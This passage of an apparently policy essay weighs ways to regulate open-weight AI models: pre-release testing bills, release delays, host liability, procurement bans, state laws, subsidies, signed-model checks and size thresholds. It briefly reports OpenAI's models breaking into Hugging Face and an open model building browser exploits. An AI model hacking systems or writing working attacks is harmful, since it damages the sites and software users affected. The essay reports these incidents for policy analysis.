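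The limit for L1 rises whenever any company releases a stronger open-weight model. That makes sense if a second dangerous model adds little to the harm from the first, but it also lets one careless developer lower the standard for everyone who uses this method. DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself, and Liu doubts that developers will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

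*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a US bill that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

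The bill would cover models with the most advanced abilities, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with such models. Whether it ever covered open-weight models would depend on how Congress defined the threshold. If Congress fixed the threshold at the level of today's best closed models, open-weight models would exceed it within months. If the threshold rose with the best closed models, open-weight models might never reach it.

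OpenAI asked Congress in September to require tests before models are released (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own plan for federal testing in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Yet bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

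Hardware vendors don't seem to be the main obstacle to testing. It would take Nvidia some time when it released its own models, but most open-weight models would stay on the market. Huang's statement in December that Americans should be able to use "rigorously evaluated" models is close to an offer that Congress could build on.

Open-weight developers could challenge the rule in court because it would require government permission before publication, as the licensing system in the Bernstein case did. In 1965 the Supreme Court told film censors to decide quickly and to accept prompt review by a judge. The Senate draft would let companies go to court, which should help the rule survive a challenge.

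American law can't force Moonshot to submit a model for testing before posting it in China. Dario Amodei argues in Anthropic's July statement that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

China's government has its own reasons to control releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but developers would face closer oversight when transferring them abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly. Beijing could therefore limit the supply of strong open-weight models more effectively than Washington can, and American vendors would have little influence over its decision.

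### How much time a delay could buy

A government could instead require developers to wait a fixed period after offering a model online before publishing its weights. During that time, software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their products, before attackers had copies they could run without supervision.

The value of this time depends partly on how far open-weight models already trail closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the two groups' hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, eight of them with non-public questions.

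| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
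| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them for public tests, so the true gap may be longer than the headline figures. The gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it fell further behind each day until the next open-weight release. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. These figures leave out any stronger models that labs have not released.

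Two to seven months is very little time to pass a law. The chip bills in the 2026 defence package had been before Congress for most of a year and were still not law in early December. If Congress started writing a rule only after a closed model showed a dangerous ability, people would probably have an open-weight model with the same ability before the rule took effect, so an agency would need to have the power to act already.

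If every developer in the world had to wait six months before releasing open weights, open-weight models would be about nine months behind the best closed models on general ability at release, and about a year behind on hacking. If only American developers had to wait, Amazon's Ergo would have come out almost a year behind the best closed models, but defenders would have gained no time because anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

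Even a worldwide delay would help with some dangers more than others. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. A six-month delay would leave plenty of time to send out a browser update, but not to prepare a defence against a new virus.

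A delay would make the newest free models less competitive with closed ones, but it would not remove them from the market. Nvidia and Dell would probably oppose a compulsory delay more strongly than testing, because a delay would hold back harmless models too.

### Hosting sites and liability

Congress could require Hugging Face and similar sites to check that a powerful model has passed its tests before offering it for download. The rule would cover Chinese models that Americans download from American sites and keep dangerous models out of many automatic software tools, though a determined user could still get them elsewhere.

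If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a duty of this kind would affect it directly. Nvidia would have to pay for the checks, but could afford them more easily than a small host, and might even welcome a rule that burdened rival sites more.

A 1996 law generally prevents people from suing a website over files that its users post. In practice, Congress has made an exception for copyright, because sites can lose their legal protection if they ignore notices about infringing files. Congress could make a similar exception for untested models, though that wouldn't settle whether the First Amendment protects weights.

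Liability rules would let victims sue the developer after they are harmed. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's October draft that would make such suits easier. With an open-weight model, the victim might have to show that the developer should have foreseen what a stranger did with an altered copy. A victim who won against a Chinese developer could still have trouble collecting damages.

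From 9 December 2026, a revised European Union directive will apply stricter rules to defective software, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify for the exemption.

Either law would pose little risk to chip designers unless it also covered the companies that supply the computing power. Nvidia would be exposed mainly through its Nemotron models. Model developers and their investors would oppose liability most strongly, as they did when California considered SB 1047.

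### Purchasing and disclosure

Governments have the most freedom when they act as customers. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on Kaspersky's software in government systems, and two years later a federal judge rejected Huawei's challenge to a similar law. The ban on Chinese models in federal contract work that two House chairmen recommend would therefore have a strong legal basis.

If the government banned its agencies from buying Chinese models, Dell and HP could sell them the same machines with other models installed, and Nvidia might gain users for Nemotron. The ban could protect government data from a flawed or hostile model. It would do nothing about criminals who use Chinese models, or about an American open-weight model that helped someone make a weapon.

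The administration's disclosure plan would also discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Airbnb has already tried to reassure people by telling Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses Chinese ones only through American providers (AsiaOne).

Courts usually allow the government to make companies state plain facts about their products. But in 2014 a federal appeals court objected to a rule making companies say on their websites that certain products had not been found "conflict free", a label about minerals linked to wars in central Africa. A notice that a service uses Qwen is more factual than that label, but companies might still argue that its purpose is to shame them. Officials would also have to decide how much an American company must change a Chinese model before the model stops counting as Chinese.

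### State transparency laws

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models. All three laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and none bans open weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

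These laws could change a lot if they reached Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies. The companies had published safety results for only nine of those releases, or 1.1%, by launch. They may have tested more models privately.

But SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach that threshold after training on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it would need to reach the European Union's and far more than developers usually use. Later training stages also count, so the model's total operations could be higher than this estimate implies. Still, the world's best open-weight model may fall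 below California's threshold even though it is only three months behind the best closed one.

The laws cost hardware vendors almost nothing, and Nvidia would have to comply only if one of its own models crossed the threshold. Huang still wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to suspend state AI laws for three years, and the Senate draft would also override them. If Congress did this without passing a testing rule, it would remove the main American safety requirements that now apply to developers.

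### Public money for safer open models

A government could also pay for open-weight models on condition that developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and test the models before release. Vendors would support this, because developers would spend much of the money on computing. Their July letter asked for this kind of help.

Such programmes already exist on a small scale. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

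A subsidy would probably face fewer legal obstacles than any restriction. It could give companies a safer alternative to Chinese models and improve methods for making weights resistant to misuse. But it couldn't stop another developer from releasing a dangerous model, and people would choose the safe model only if it were good enough.

### Checks built into devices

A device mandate would try to control open-weight models when people run them. The most direct version would use signed models, much as iPhones use signed apps:

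1. An approved body tests a model and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.
2. The body signs the hash.
3. A phone or PC recalculates the hash when someone opens the model and checks the signature.
4. If the check fails, the device refuses to run the model.

Checking a signature takes little computation, and a recent laptop could hash a 4 GB model in a few seconds. Apple already runs a similar check on iPhone apps, so it could add one for models without changing how its phones work.

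PC makers would have to change much more. Windows and Linux PCs let owners run almost any program, including ones they wrote themselves. A language model uses the same multiplications as a game or a weather simulation, so the processor can't distinguish between them. To apply the check reliably, makers would have to block all unapproved software. Programmers, scientists and many businesses would then lose the main reason to buy a general-purpose computer.

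Retraining also adds work, because even a harmless change to the weights produces a new hash, so the new version needs its own signature. Reviewing the 100,000 or more models derived from Qwen, at one day each, would take about 450 people a full year. Automatic approval would be faster but would provide less protection.

Hardware attestation lets a device prove to someone else what software it is running. A security chip records a hash of each program that loads when the device starts, then signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. A remote server compares the record with a list of approved software. Most recent PCs have a suitable security chip because Windows 11 requires one, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also support attestation.

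A developer could use attestation to send encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that run approved software. A hospital could run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' data there, while the developer's safeguards stayed in place. But the hospital couldn't freely examine, copy or retrain the model, so the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Attestation also couldn't restrict weights that a developer had already published without encryption.

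Nvidia has little reason to oppose voluntary attestation, since it sells the chips either way, and closed labs could use attestation to reach customers who won't send their data to a cloud. But if attestation were required on every PC, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Microsoft, HP and Lenovo would all bear the cost, and they would probably unite against the requirement as computer companies did in 2002.

Congress would have to pass a new law, because no federal agency clearly has the power to impose such a check. Civil-liberties groups would object that whoever controlled the approvals could decide which software Americans may run. The mandate would also take years to have much effect, because many PCs stay in use for five years or more. Even if every new PC had the check from 2028, PCs without it would remain common into the 2030s.

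### A threshold above device-sized models

If opposition from PC and phone makers is so hard to overcome, a government might try to regulate only models too large to run on their devices. Suppose Congress required pre-release tests only for open-weight models with more than 300 billion parameters, which are too large even for a workstation with 128 GB of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra would all need tests.

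Apple, HP and Qualcomm would have little reason to oppose such a rule. But none of them signed the July letter, so Congress would be winning over companies that had hardly campaigned on the issue. AMD, Intel, Dell and Lenovo sell to data centres as well as to PC buyers, so the exemption would protect only part of their business. Nvidia, the vendor that has campaigned hardest, would gain the least.

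The exemption would still be useful if it kept PC makers neutral. A rule that covered every model could bring them into the campaign, along with the app developers who depend on small models. Data-centre vendors might not fight very hard either, since testing costs them much less than a ban would.

The bigger problem is that small models keep improving. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability on 1 January 2027. A large open-weight model might have the same ability between April and August. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a gaming card, so one of those might have it between July and the end of the year. The threshold would therefore delay public access by nine months at most, and perhaps not at all.

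Congress could keep lowering the threshold. If the size needed for a given ability halved every six months, a 320-billion-parameter model's abilities would fit into 80 billion parameters after one year and 20 billion after two. The rule would then cover models that run on workstations and, soon after, laptops. PC makers would have good reason to join the opposition once the rule began to affect their customers.

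In the 1990s, officials raised the performance thresholds in export controls on computers as ordinary machines improved, which pleased computer makers. Officials would have to keep lowering a threshold on model size, so each revision would add opponents.

A threshold based on ability would avoid this problem. Developers would run a quick standard test on every model, and only models that did well on dangerous tasks would need a full evaluation. Anthropic favours an approach like this, in which less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Such a rule would treat a dangerous 20-billion-parameter model the same as a dangerous 2-trillion-parameter one, but PC makers would know from the start that it might eventually affect their products.

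Congress could combine the two by giving small models an exemption that expires after two years unless renewed. PC makers would then have the harder task of persuading Congress to act, a task that would fall to safety advocates if the exemption were permanent.

### Designing around the vendors, or waiting for an incident

Some advocates of regulation may conclude that they should ask only for what vendors will tolerate, and California's experience offers some support for this. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed the narrower SB 53 a year later, after its sponsor had dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. A limited law can also create the testers, standards and reporting systems that a stronger one would need.

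But a law designed this way may exempt what vendors sell, whether or not it is safe. The 300-billion-parameter threshold would have this problem within about a year. Advocates might also concede too much, because companies often call a rule unworkable before they find a way to comply with it.

A serious incident could make today's political limits irrelevant. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). An attack that killed people would create far more pressure, and few legislators would then care how regulation affected workstation sales.

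The July incident also shows that this route is unreliable, since the Senate talks on AI safety had stalled two months later. A law passed after a disaster can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a frightened Congress may choose a broad ban over a careful test. The Megaspeed scandal helped the chip bills partly because their supporters had already written them and added them to the Senate's draft. So advocates who expect an incident have as much reason to prepare a workable bill now as those who don't.

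### The case that the vendors are right

Nvidia profits from open-weight models, but its arguments for them may still be right. If the models' benefits to privacy, research and competition outweigh their risks, vendors that block a restriction also protect the public.

Opponents of open-weight models have commercial interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both labs stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks limiting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

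The vendors' case is strongest against a ban, which Amodei also opposes, and weaker against testing. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology and refused none of the dangerous tasks it was given in those fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals matter less in an open-weight model because users can train them away, which makes it more important to know before release what the model can do.

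If open-weight models are as safe as the vendors believe, most should pass such tests easily. The vendors' best remaining objection is that the tests might become so expensive that only rich labs could afford to release a model.
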